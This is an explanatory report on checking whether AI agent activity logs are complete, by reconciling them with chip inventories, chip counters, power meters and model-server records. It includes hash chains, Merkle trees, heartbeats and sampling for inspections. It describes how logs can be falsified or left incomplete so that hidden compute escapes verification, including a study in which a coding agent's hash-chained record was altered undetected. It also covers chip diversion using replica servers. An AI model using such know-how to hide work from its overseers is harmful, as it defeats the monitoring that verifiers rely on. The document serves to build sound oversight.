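# Checking that AI activity logs are complete: comparing them with independent measurements of compute and power

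## What a signed log proves and what it cannot

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps. It reads an instruction, calls a tool such as a search engine or a code editor, reads the result and chooses the next step. Companies run many agents in data centers, on processors built for AI work. Some of these agents do AI research, which includes writing training code, starting experiments and comparing the results. An activity log records an agent's work as it happens. A regulator or a customer may want to rely on this log, as may a foreign government whose treaty partner has promised not to do certain research. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. According to Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, this duty starts in December 2027 for the first group of uses.

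The operator (some papers say "prover") runs the data center and declares what ran there. The verifier is an outside party that checks the declaration and does not trust the operator. Cryptography gives the verifier a good way to detect later changes to the log, but no way to detect whether anything was missing from the start. For that, the verifier needs evidence from outside the log, such as a count of the chips, readings from counters on the chips, or an electricity meter. Comparing what the logs account for with these measurements is called reconciliation, the word accountants use for checking a firm's books against its bank statements.

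### Entries, hashes and signatures

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to record an agent's inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans that the agent rejected. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds permission checks, use of credentials, changes to the agent's memory and network requests. To add up computing work, a verifier most needs the entries for model calls and for jobs that the agent launched. Entries for model calls should record which model was called, when, and how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) were involved. Entries for jobs should record the code, the number of chips and the start and end times. Many logs lack these details. Zhao's sample entries, for an agent that sends email, record the agent's version, the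 user, the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment and the time. A verifier could use them to reconstruct who sent what, but they contain no information about chips.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string computed from a file of any length. Changing one letter of the file produces a quite different string. In a hash-chained log, every entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone later edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501, and a verifier who recomputes the chain finds the break. The operator could still rewrite everything from entry 500 onward with fresh hashes, so an outsider should hold a recent hash as a checkpoint. A digital signature ties the entries to whoever holds a secret key. *Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks log protection in four levels: none, append-only storage, hash chains and signatures. Most agents are near the bottom of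 this ranking and keep their logs in a plain file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

These techniques protect integrity, the property that nobody has altered, removed or reordered the recorded entries. Completeness is the separate property that the log contains everything it should.

### A perfect log of half a data center

A hypothetical site has 10,000 AI chips, each able to perform at most 10^15 operations a second. An operation is one elementary arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. When the numbers are floating-point, as they usually are in AI, it is called a FLOP. Over 30 days the site could perform up to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The verifier can also count in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip available or in use for one hour. The site has 7.2 million chip-hours over the same 30 days. The operator's logs account for 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Every signature verifies, the chain has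 no break, and the checkpoint matches.

Suppose that all the logged work ran on 5,000 of the chips, while the other 5,000 spent the month on jobs that never reached the logging software. The log could be identical to one from a site where all 10,000 chips shared the declared work. The two cases differ in utilization, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a workload achieves, which is 54 percent in the first case and 27 percent in the second. Both figures are ordinary. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, the hardware and the software.

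Zhao uses this kind of ambiguity to prove that a verifier who reads only records written by the audited party can never soundly confirm the claim that a person approved every action an agent took. For any history in which the claim holds, there is another in which the agent took one more action, without approval, and nobody recorded it. Signatures and checkpoints are the same in both histories, so the verifier can't tell them apart. One authenticated violation is enough to refute the claim. As Zhao points out, auditing standards have long distinguished between whether the recorded events occurred and whether every event reached the books. To check the second, auditors start from outside sources and trace events to the books.

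Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its record and made the program falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software.

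Logs can also have gaps without any bad intent. SWE-agent, another coding agent that Dai and colleagues ran exactly as released, rejects some of the model's replies, such as those with several tool calls, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Its records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. Generating the rejected replies still used chip time. Dai and colleagues also kept a second record, outside the agent's own software, of the traffic between that software and the model. Comparing the agent's records with this one exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no alarm on 84 clean records.

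Designers of tamper-evident logs know that tamper evidence doesn't prove completeness. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which anchors its hashes in a blockchain, lists completeness as a non-goal. A log format that must account for every stretch of a chip's time can reveal some gaps, but it still relies on the operator to report truthfully what the chip was doing.

### From training runs to compute accounting

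The idea of using hardware as the outside record grew out of proposals for policing large training runs. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a three-part system. Firmware on the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in memory and keep its hash. The operator would store a transcript of each training run, with data, settings and intermediate weights, so that a verifier could match every snapshot to a declared run. Governments would track the supply of chips to keep operators from secretly stockpiling them. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips. Later work kept the idea that operators can help show they did no forbidden training run by accounting for the runs they did.

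Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggested a cruder check in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, which is to estimate the number of FLOP from a data center's energy use. They warned that this might catch only large violations.

"Compute accounting" is the name that Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use for the fuller procedure, which they credit to the then unpublished report by Baker and colleagues. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did. The verifier tests the registry, for instance by re-execution: running a piece of the declared work again, in a data center that both sides trust, to see whether the result and the cost match. The operator then argues that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. The term itself is older. From 2020 on it meant estimating how much compute a cloud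 customer had used; Baker and colleagues made it a comparison of two totals, the compute that was available or used and the compute that declared work explains. Their simplest version is a division:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Cloud providers can use the same relation to calculate a customer's total compute. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) does this by multiplying peak rate, utilization, active seconds and number of chips.

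The result depends on the utilization the verifier assumes. At the invented site, a verifier who assumes 54 percent finds that the logged work accounts for 3.6 million chip-hours and leaves another 3.6 million unexplained. If the operator was in fact running all the chips at 27 percent, this is a false alarm about half the data center. A verifier who accepts 27 percent finds nothing unexplained, and would miss 5,000 chips doing something else. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume a high but achievable utilization and help honest operators reach it. This protects against hidden work but puts operators whose workloads are inefficient for good reasons at some disadvantage. The verifier therefore needs evidence of how heavily the chips were used, in addition to chip counts and logs.

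Besides power and chip activity, network traffic could serve as outside evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier hash and timestamp all traffic between a data center and the outside world, then ask the operator to show later that declared work explains it.

### Why agent research is harder to account for

Compute accounting was first aimed at large-scale AI. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They doubt that power meters and similar sensors would detect small deployments, which could fall within the margin of error. Shavit excludes small-scale training.

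PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, took 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP to train by Shavit's figures. At an assumed utilization of 40 percent, a run of that size would take about 1.8 million chip-hours, a quarter of the invented site's monthly total. Research experiments are much smaller. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than eight H100 chips' worth of computing capacity, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip with about the same peak rate as the invented chips.) At 40 percent utilization, 10^21 FLOP takes some 700 chip-hours, one ten-thousandth of the site's monthly total. If one percent of that total went unexplained, it would be enough for about a hundred such experiments.

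These figures come from Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which treats them as a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. They mainly cover the paper that introduced each innovation and leave out the earlier work behind it. However, few of those researchers had a reason to save compute, as someone working under a restriction would.

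Other evidence supports this. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) analyzes the runs behind Moshi, a speech model. Only four of 1,472 failed runs used more than one GPU-year, which is 8,760 chip-hours, or 0.12 percent of the invented site's monthly chip-hours. Of 80 ablation runs, in which researchers remove or change one component to see what it contributes, 13 used more than one GPU-year.

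Agents add a second kind of small work, the model calls they make to read papers, plan, write code and interpret results. Scher expects that AI systems may come to do most or all AI research, and notes that running a model takes relatively few chips. A forbidden project might then consist of thousands of calls and short jobs, each of which looks like the permitted work around it. But many ideas that do well in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a serious program eventually needs bigger tests, which reconciliation is more likely to catch than the first experiment.

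### The balance

All of the site's capacity has to go somewhere:

capacity = declared compute + legitimate unlogged compute + idle capacity + hidden compute

Declared compute is the compute that the logs account for. Legitimate unlogged compute is work that nobody meant to conceal, such as hardware tests, crashed jobs or SWE-agent's rejected replies. Hidden compute is work on the monitored chips that the operator kept out of the logs. The meaning of idle capacity depends on the unit. In chip-hours, it is the time when chips had no work. In operations, it also includes the large number of operations that busy chips could have performed at their peak rate but did not. Subtracting the declared 0.7 × 10^25 FLOP from the capacity of 2.6 × 10^25 leaves 1.9 × 10^25, but at ordinary utilization much of that difference is operations that the chips never performed.

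| Term | Invented site, 30 days | What constrains it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP; 7.2 million chip-hours | A count of the chips, their peak rate and the length of the period |
| Declared compute | 7 × 10^24 FLOP | The logs, with re-execution of samples to confirm the work and its cost |
| Legitimate unlogged compute | Unknown at first | Maintenance and failure records, and experience of honest operation |
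| Idle capacity | Unknown at first | Activity counters on the chips; power meters |
| Hidden compute | Unknown | No direct measurement; an upper limit follows from the other terms |

Counters and meters give an estimate of the total compute used, and subtracting the declared amount leaves the unexplained compute, whatever its cause. They cannot distinguish hidden work from legitimate unlogged work. Re-execution matters because an operator can make the unexplained amount look smaller by overstating the declared work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that outsiders can verify the amount and allocation of compute now or soon, but that power meters cannot show what the chips computed.

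Electricity gives a second balance. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, divide a machine's energy use into declared work, hidden work, and overhead such as idle draw and cooling. To go undetected, hidden work must use no more energy than honest operation could explain, and its operations must fit into the machine time that declared work leaves free. The energy test alone is weak because energy use per operation varies greatly. However, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, monitored a chip's current over time and detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work.

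Capacity is the first term to establish. If a chip is missing from the count, its whole month of work is missing from both sides of the equation, and careful logging and metering of the remaining chips cannot correct the omission.

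## Fixing the boundary and checking the declared chips

Before anyone counts chips, the operator and the verifier have to agree on which buildings, rooms and racks the balance covers, and on its exact start and end times. At the example site, the boundary could be one building with everything in it, including the storeroom for spare chips and the repair bench. The logs, the chip counters and the power meters must all cover the same space and time. If the logs start an hour later than the meters, up to 10,000 chip-hours go unexplained, enough for about 14 small research experiments of 10^21 FLOP each. The operator should split any job that runs past the end of the period and declare only the part inside it. Periods should follow one another without a gap, so that the closing inventory of one is the opening inventory of the next.

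Deciding how small a site the rules should cover is harder. Scher and Thiergart consider excluding data centers with few AI chips, but warn that a developer might spread a large training run across several sites of, say, 5,000 chips each. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that training across many sites will lose little efficiency, and conclude that verification must cover small data centers as well as large ones. Research by AI agents strengthens the case for covering small sites, because a small experiment needs only a few chips, with no connection to any others.

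### What an undeclared chip does to the balance

Suppose the operator of the example site also runs 500 chips that are not on the list. In 30 days they supply 360,000 chip-hours, or about 5 × 10^23 FLOP at 40 percent utilization, which is enough for about 500 small experiments. These chips don't change the verifier's figures for capacity or declared compute, so they don't change the unexplained compute either. A power meter might reveal them, but only if they draw on the metered supply.

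For this reason Baker and colleagues separate accounting for the use of known data centers from making sure that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. Reconciliation only does the first. Nuclear inspections in Iraq showed that the second is also necessary. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first relied heavily on routine inspections of individual facilities, which, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

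Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onward instead of searching for covert data centers, because few companies make advanced chips and a covert site may be hard to find. Many chips are probably already outside official channels. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, 45 times the number at the example site.

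### Listing and counting the chips

The operator starts by declaring an inventory, which should list each chip's serial number, model, location (building, rack and server), installation date, and whether it is in use, in storage or broken. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends that inspectors receive the serial numbers, a rack map, and the shipping and receiving logs before they arrive. Existing government records are a poor substitute. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has quantities and buyers from export filings, but these give cumulative shipments and don't show what is on site today. Only one class of approved foreign buyers, Data Center Validated End Users, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

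An inventory can list a chip that is not there or omit one that is. To find the first error, inspectors pick entries from the list and check the stated racks. This cannot reveal omitted chips, because they have no entries to pick. To find those, inspectors must pick racks, rooms and storage shelves from the floor plan and check that every chip there has an entry, though even a thorough search of the floor will miss chips outside the boundary. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes random inspections of both kinds, some to confirm that the registered owner still controls a registered chip and others to search data centers for unregistered clusters.

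Serial numbers are also weak evidence by themselves. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, alleges that three men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy servers that then went to China. When the manufacturer's auditors came in August 2025, they were allegedly shown thousands of non-working replicas. The defendants are also said to have put some of the same replicas, with serial-number stickers, on display for a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce. No court has yet upheld these accusations. If they are true, the list of serial numbers and the count of servers would have matched almost perfectly while the real machines were in another country.

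*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends that inspectors check that the equipment works, look for signs of tampering and confirm the identity of the people showing them around. A stronger test uses attestation, in which a running chip proves its identity with a secret key built into it, but someone with physical access to the chip might be able to extract the key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by small peculiarities of its hardware. Their method recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

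Purchase and shipment records can reveal chips that never reached the declared building. The verifier takes a sample of chips from the manufacturer's sales records and traces each one to the site through invoices, carrier tracking data and warehouse receipts. According to Epoch AI, a research group, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it imported from Nvidia. The missing chips in such a case could be in a warehouse or at another site, so the verifier should seek an explanation before treating the gap as a violation. Tracing fails where documents are forged or ownership is obscure, and it is harder when foreign resellers are involved. Wasil and colleagues suggest also looking for imports that far exceed what the declared sites in a region need, though customs data leave out chips made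 domestically.

### How many chips to check

If a share p of the entries is false and the verifier checks n entries at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a share p of the entries is false, each draw has a probability of 1 − p of picking a true entry, and the verifier finds no false entries only if all n draws pick true ones. If 1 percent of the example site's 10,000 entries are false, a sample of 300 has a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent, of including at least one false entry. Keeping that probability at 95 percent takes a sample of roughly 3/p entries, so halving the share of false entries doubles the sample needed.

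The formula allows the verifier to draw the same chip twice. A real inspector would not, so a large sample is somewhat more effective than the formula implies. The following figures for the invented site account for this.

| False entries | Share of the list | Checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one | Chip-hours these chips could supply elsewhere in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | about 295 | 72,000 |
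| 50 | 0.5% | about 580 | 36,000 |
| 10 | 0.1% | about 2,600 | 7,200 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 9,500 | 720 |

A single missing chip is enough to run one small experiment a month, and the verifier would have to check nearly every chip at the site to have a good chance of noticing its absence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits would probably be enough to catch diversion, since a data center for frontier training needs many chips. This reasoning holds for training runs of that size but not for small experiments. To catch diversion for those, the verifier would need to authenticate every chip electronically and physically inspect a sample to confirm that the electronic responses are genuine.

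The 95 percent chance of detection also assumes that an inspector recognizes every false entry. If inspectors recognize only half of the replicas they examine, the chance for the sample of 300 falls to 1 − 0.995^300, or 78 percent. Detection is also less likely when false entries are grouped. Suppose the site has eight chips in each server, and a server's entries are either all real or all false. An inspector who checks every chip in 38 servers examines 304 chips but makes only 38 independent draws, so the chance of detection is about 32 percent. To reach 95 percent, the inspector would have to check more than 250 of the 1,250 servers.

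Finally, the operator must not know the sample in advance. The verifier should receive the full inventory first, then choose the entries and check them before anyone can move equipment. The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, mentions "periodic" audits as one option. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert in law, objects that this wording doesn't require random or short-notice visits. This is a serious weakness for sampling, because the formula assumes that true and false entries are equally likely to be chosen.

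### Chips that arrive, fail and move

An inspection shows which chips are present on one day, but the balance is calculated from capacity over the whole period, so the operator should keep a dated record of every change. A chip installed at the start of day 21 adds 240 chip-hours to the 30-day total instead of 720. A spare in the storeroom adds none, but it must be on the list because someone could plug it in.

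Honest operators also replace chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, the example site would replace about four chips in 30 days. If each replacement took two days, the site would lose about 200 chip-hours. An operator who reports 100 chips as broken for the whole month removes 72,000 chip-hours from the site's capacity. At the study's rate, 100 failures would take more than two years. The study covers a single group of chips and leaves out faults that staff repaired without a replacement, so an honest operator may report a higher number. The verifier should ask to see the broken chips or, if they have gone back to the manufacturer, the manufacturer's receipt.

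Between visits, cameras and seals can help. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips once and then install cameras to make sure that none leave. Cameras show that someone carried a box out, though not always what was inside. Wasil and colleagues point to the IAEA's numbered seals on nuclear material, which show inspectors at their next visit whether anyone has opened a container. A seal on a storeroom or a rack of spares would work the same way, but it reveals an opening only after the fact and gives no information about chips that were never behind it.

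The verifier can also ask the operator to send in particular chips, chosen by serial number, within 24 to 48 hours. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates this method as highly effective and expects it to add little to the normal work of replacing failed chips. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are less convinced. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise says that mail-in inspections are not secure enough. The short deadline makes it likely that the chip was nearby, but a chip sent by courier could have come from any building in the area, inside or outside the boundary.

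### Wiring and cooling as a ceiling

A building can't run more chips than its electrical and cooling equipment can support. Suppose, using invented figures, that the example site can deliver 20 megawatts and that a busy chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling. The site could then run at most about 14,300 chips. The operator declared 10,000, which leaves room for about 4,300 more.

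The real ceiling may be higher, because chips running below full power need less electricity and cooling. The same supply could run 20,000 chips at one kilowatt each. Operators also have honest reasons to install more capacity than they use, such as backup and planned expansion. The ceiling is therefore weak evidence about whether a site has a few hundred undeclared chips. It is more useful for detecting an exaggerated inventory. If the building could deliver only 5 megawatts, it could not run 10,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, and the verifier would have to ask where the rest were. Metering the power the site actually draws gives a tighter limit than its installed capacity.

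### Registries and location checks in 2025 and 2026

A central registry would give the verifier a list of chips that the operator did not write. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering every high-performance AI chip at manufacture and recording its owners, declared use and any transfer between organizations or countries. *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise et al., CSET, September 2026) recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales.

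Nvidia already offers operators an inventory tool, Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia, operators install a small program on their servers and can then see their chips by location. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* that using the tool was voluntary when Nvidia announced it. By the end of November 2026 it covered 100,000 chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Nvidia also plans location checks for specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States, but has given no start date. A server without this program does not appear in the inventory.

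Location checks usually time a chip's reply to a message. A trusted server at a known place sends the message, the chip signs its reply with its key, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond puts the chip no more than 100 kilometers away. CSET compared the cost of this method with that of physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. CSET still wants inspections to follow up suspicious results.

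Timing is too coarse for the balance, however. According to Voltgrid News, CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which may be enough to show that a chip is in the right country but not that it is in the right building. Chips in transit or in storage can't reply at all. The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for exported chips, through inspections, company statements or timed signals. In November 2026 it was still one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The semiconductor industry's association had called the act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could meet them.

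## Designing records so that missing entries show

In the balance, capacity comes from the inventory and declared compute comes from the logs, so every missing log entry adds to the unexplained compute. Some log designs make omissions detectable, though none can force an operator to record everything. If a verifier can see that entries 400 to 410 are missing, they can ask the operator about those eleven events, which is easier than arguing about a monthly total.

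### Six kinds of omission

Suppose an agent at the example site makes 1,000 model calls in a day. Its log could be incomplete in six ways:

- An event never reached the log, because the agent made a call by a route that the logging software does not watch.
- Someone cut off the end, so that the log stops at entry 950. Security researchers call this truncation.
- Someone removed entries from the middle, such as 400 to 410.
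- The operator shows one version of the log to the verifier and another to a customer. This is a fork.
- A whole server ran without any logging software.
- The server crashed after making a call and before recording it.

Most of these can happen by accident as well as on purpose.

### What hash chains and Merkle trees reveal

A hash chain exposes missing entries in the same way as edited ones. If entries 400 to 410 disappear, entry 411 still contains the hash of entry 410, which matches nothing in the log. If someone recomputed the rest of the chain, only an outside checkpoint would reveal the gap. Removing the last 50 entries of a 1,000-entry log requires no recomputation, because the remaining 950 already form a valid chain.

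In a Merkle tree, the software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash, the root, remains. Changing, adding or removing any entry changes the root. In a log of eight entries, the operator can prove that entry 3 is present by supplying the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The verifier combines these with entry 3 and checks that the result equals the root. Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* reports that their program needed a 3-kilobyte proof for a log of 80 million events, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

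A verifier can also use the tree to check that a log has only grown. Suppose it received one root after three entries and another after seven. It can recompute both roots from five hashes: the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, the hashes of entries 3, 4 and 7, and the joint hash of entries 5 and 6. If both match the roots it received, the first three entries are the same in both versions. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal, 2026) suggests storing each root with the number of entries at that time, so that a shortened log is easy to spot.

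| Omission | Does a hash chain reveal it? | Does a Merkle tree reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event never recorded | No. The next entry links to the last recorded one. | No. The tree has no leaf for the event. |
| End cut off | Only if someone outside holds a hash of a missing entry. | Only if someone outside holds a root that covers the missing entries. |
| Gap in the middle | Yes, unless the operator recomputes all later entries and nobody outside holds an original hash. | Yes, if someone outside holds a root that covers the gap. |
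| Two versions | No. Each version is valid by itself. | Only if the readers compare roots. |
| Machine without logging | No. There is no chain to check. | No. There is no tree to check. |
| Crash before recording | No. The log never received the entry. | No. The log never received the entry. |

To detect a fork, readers have to exchange what they received. Crosby and Wallach require everyone who adds an event to send the resulting commitment, a signed root, to the auditors immediately. Alternatively, the operator can publish its commitments where all auditors see the same ones. They also note that a log is not tamper-evident if the operator knows that nobody will check a particular commitment, because the operator could change the entries it covers without anyone noticing.

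### Tests on a log of 10,000 events

*Agent Flight Recorder* reports a test of these differences. The researchers built a recorder for AI agents in layers, starting with plain logs, then adding a hash chain, then Merkle trees over batches of 100 events, and finally publishing each batch's root on a public blockchain. Each root also included the previous one, so that a missing batch would show. The researchers tampered with a 10,000-event log at eight positions spread through it and at its last two events.

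| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain exposed the change at nine of the ten positions, hence the 90 percent. It missed the final event because no later event contained its hash. That is only one position among 10,000, but Ma and Tsudik observe in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that an intruder is especially likely to want to delete the most recent entries.

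Merkle trees closed this gap because the recorder had already computed a root for the final batch. The test log's length was a multiple of 100, the batch size, so its last event belonged to a complete batch. In a log of 10,050 events, the last 50 would have no root yet, unless the recorder also closed incomplete batches. To detect the forks, the researchers compared the second version of the log with the roots they had published for the first.

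The perfect scores apply only to events that had reached the recorder. If someone suppresses an event before the recorder closes its batch, the log alone gives no sign of it. The events were also synthetic, and the researchers ran the detection test only once.

The full system added about 48 microseconds per event and used 512 bytes of storage. Publishing a root for every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events at the fees the researchers assumed. They consider a blockchain useful when the parties have not agreed on a neutral recipient. In reconciliation, the operator can send its roots directly to the verifier.

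### Who holds the keys

Much of the older research assumes that a machine is trustworthy until an intruder takes it over. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, by Schneier and Kelsey, describes a scheme in which the machine adds to each entry a code computed with a secret key. The machine shares the first key with a trusted server. After each entry, it replaces the key with the key's hash and erases the old key. An intruder who arrives after entry 1,000 finds only the next key and can't work out the earlier ones from it. The intruder can delete old entries but can't write replacements that the server would accept.

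Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that their scheme does not protect anything the machine writes after an attacker takes it over. They also acknowledge that the scheme cannot prevent deletions and reveals them only if the machine eventually contacts the server.

Ma and Tsudik also found that a server will accept a log that stops at entry 950 if it doesn't know how many entries to expect. In their solution, the machine keeps a single running code for the whole log. It merges each new entry's code into the running code, then erases the entry's separate code. To cut the log at entry 950, an intruder would need the running code as it stood after that entry, which no longer exists.

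Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, refined this in XLog, the cryptographic part of their logging system Nitro. If a log has only one code and it fails to match, the auditor knows that something changed but not where. XLog therefore saves the running code from time to time, so the auditor can accept everything up to the last saved code that matches. XLog has to encrypt the saved codes because an intruder could otherwise delete recent entries and put back the old code that matched the shortened log. This was possible in KennyLoggings, an earlier system that stored the codes unencrypted.

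These schemes are less helpful for reconciliation, where the verifier doesn't trust the operator. The operator sets up the logging machine and could keep a copy of the first key, which is enough to compute a valid code for any log, including one with entries removed. The schemes can protect an honest operator's log from a dishonest employee, an outside attacker or an agent that takes control of a server. To detect changes made by the operator itself, the verifier needs hashes that left the site before the operator decided to change anything.

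### Turning silence into evidence

Sequence numbers are the simplest way to make a gap visible. If the log jumps from entry 399 to entry 411, eleven entries are missing. The numbers should be assigned before events reach the recorder, for example by the model server when it sends a reply. If the recorder numbers entries as it writes them, an event it misses leaves no gap. If the model server had numbered its replies to SWE-agent, the rejected replies that the agent failed to record would have left gaps.

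*Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) uses time instead of a count. Its tree has a leaf for every possible timestamp in an hour, and leaves without an entry are marked empty, so the root also fixes which moments had no entry. A trusted third party stores about 8 kilobytes per device per hour, which is enough to locate later tampering to within a second. For the 1,250 servers of the invented site, that would be about 7 gigabytes over 30 days.

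A heartbeat is an entry that a recorder writes at regular intervals even when nothing has happened, so the verifier knows how many entries to expect. Ma and Tsudik considered logging at a fixed rate as a defense against truncation but thought it wasteful, since most events come at irregular times. The devices they had in mind included small ones such as medical implants. A data center can handle the extra entries more easily. If each of the example site's servers wrote one heartbeat a minute, the site would produce 54 million in 30 days, or about 28 gigabytes at 512 bytes each.

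A small experiment of 700 chip-hours on one eight-chip server takes 87.5 hours, during which the server should write 5,250 heartbeats, one per minute. If they are missing, the verifier knows which server to ask about and for what period. If they are present but record the server as idle, the operator has made a definite claim that the verifier can test against a chip counter or a power meter. The verifier needs that test because a heartbeat by itself proves only that the recorder was running.

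Heartbeats also help detect machines that have no logging software, if those machines are in the inventory. The verifier can require every listed server to open a log at the start of the period. Ma and Tsudik use such an opening entry so that nobody can delete an entire log and pretend it never existed.

With closing commitments, the operator sends the verifier the current root and the number of entries at fixed times, such as every hour. After that, it can't shorten that hour's log unnoticed. Ma and Tsudik describe a similar feature in an older scheme by Bellare and Yee, where a special entry at the end of each period records the number of entries in it. Shorter periods give the operator less time to decide to remove entries, but they don't help if it planned the omission in advance. The schedule has to be strict. *Agent Flight Recorder* warns that an operator might delay its commitments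 and recommends monitoring whether they arrive regularly.

A closing entry is also useful when a log ends for good, because it distinguishes a log that the software closed properly from one that simply stopped.

To keep a crash from hiding a call, the agent's software can record the intended call and its number before making it, then record the result afterward. If the server crashes during the call, the log will contain the intended call but no result. The verifier can't tell from this whether the call went out, but knows which call to ask about. Honest sites have crashes too, so a missing result doesn't by itself show that a site is hiding something.

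Delays in logging can also cause losses without a crash. Many systems queue events and write them to the log later. Under heavy load, the existing systems that Zhao and colleagues tested lost between 31 and 98 percent of their records, while Nitro lost almost none. An agent log is unlikely to lose as much, because these systems record requests to the operating system, which are far more frequent than an agent's model calls. If a system drops records before it signs them, the rest still form a valid log. Numbering events before they enter the queue would expose such losses, and making each action wait until its first entry is safely stored would prevent many of them.

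### Records on both sides of an exchange

A model call involves at least two programs, the agent's software and the model server. If each keeps its own log, a call missing from one may still be in the other. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a general system of this kind for networks of computers. Each computer keeps a secure log of the messages it sends and receives. Other computers can request that log and replay it to check whether the computer followed the rules. If a computer doesn't acknowledge a message, the others treat it as suspect until it does.

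One of their examples shows why several records sometimes need to be combined. A server has 10 units of storage and grants 5 to one client and 8 to another. Each client sees an ordinary grant, and they discover that the server promised 13 units only when they compare their records. Similarly, an operator could use the same chip-hours to explain work in two customers' logs.

The following example from the invented site compares an agent's log with that of its model server, which numbers requests as they arrive.

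| Request | Agent's log | Model server's log |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 14:00, 6,000 tokens | 14:00, 6,000 tokens |
| 102 | 14:01, 9,000 tokens | 14:01, 9,000 tokens |
| 103 | No entry | 14:03, 48,000 tokens |
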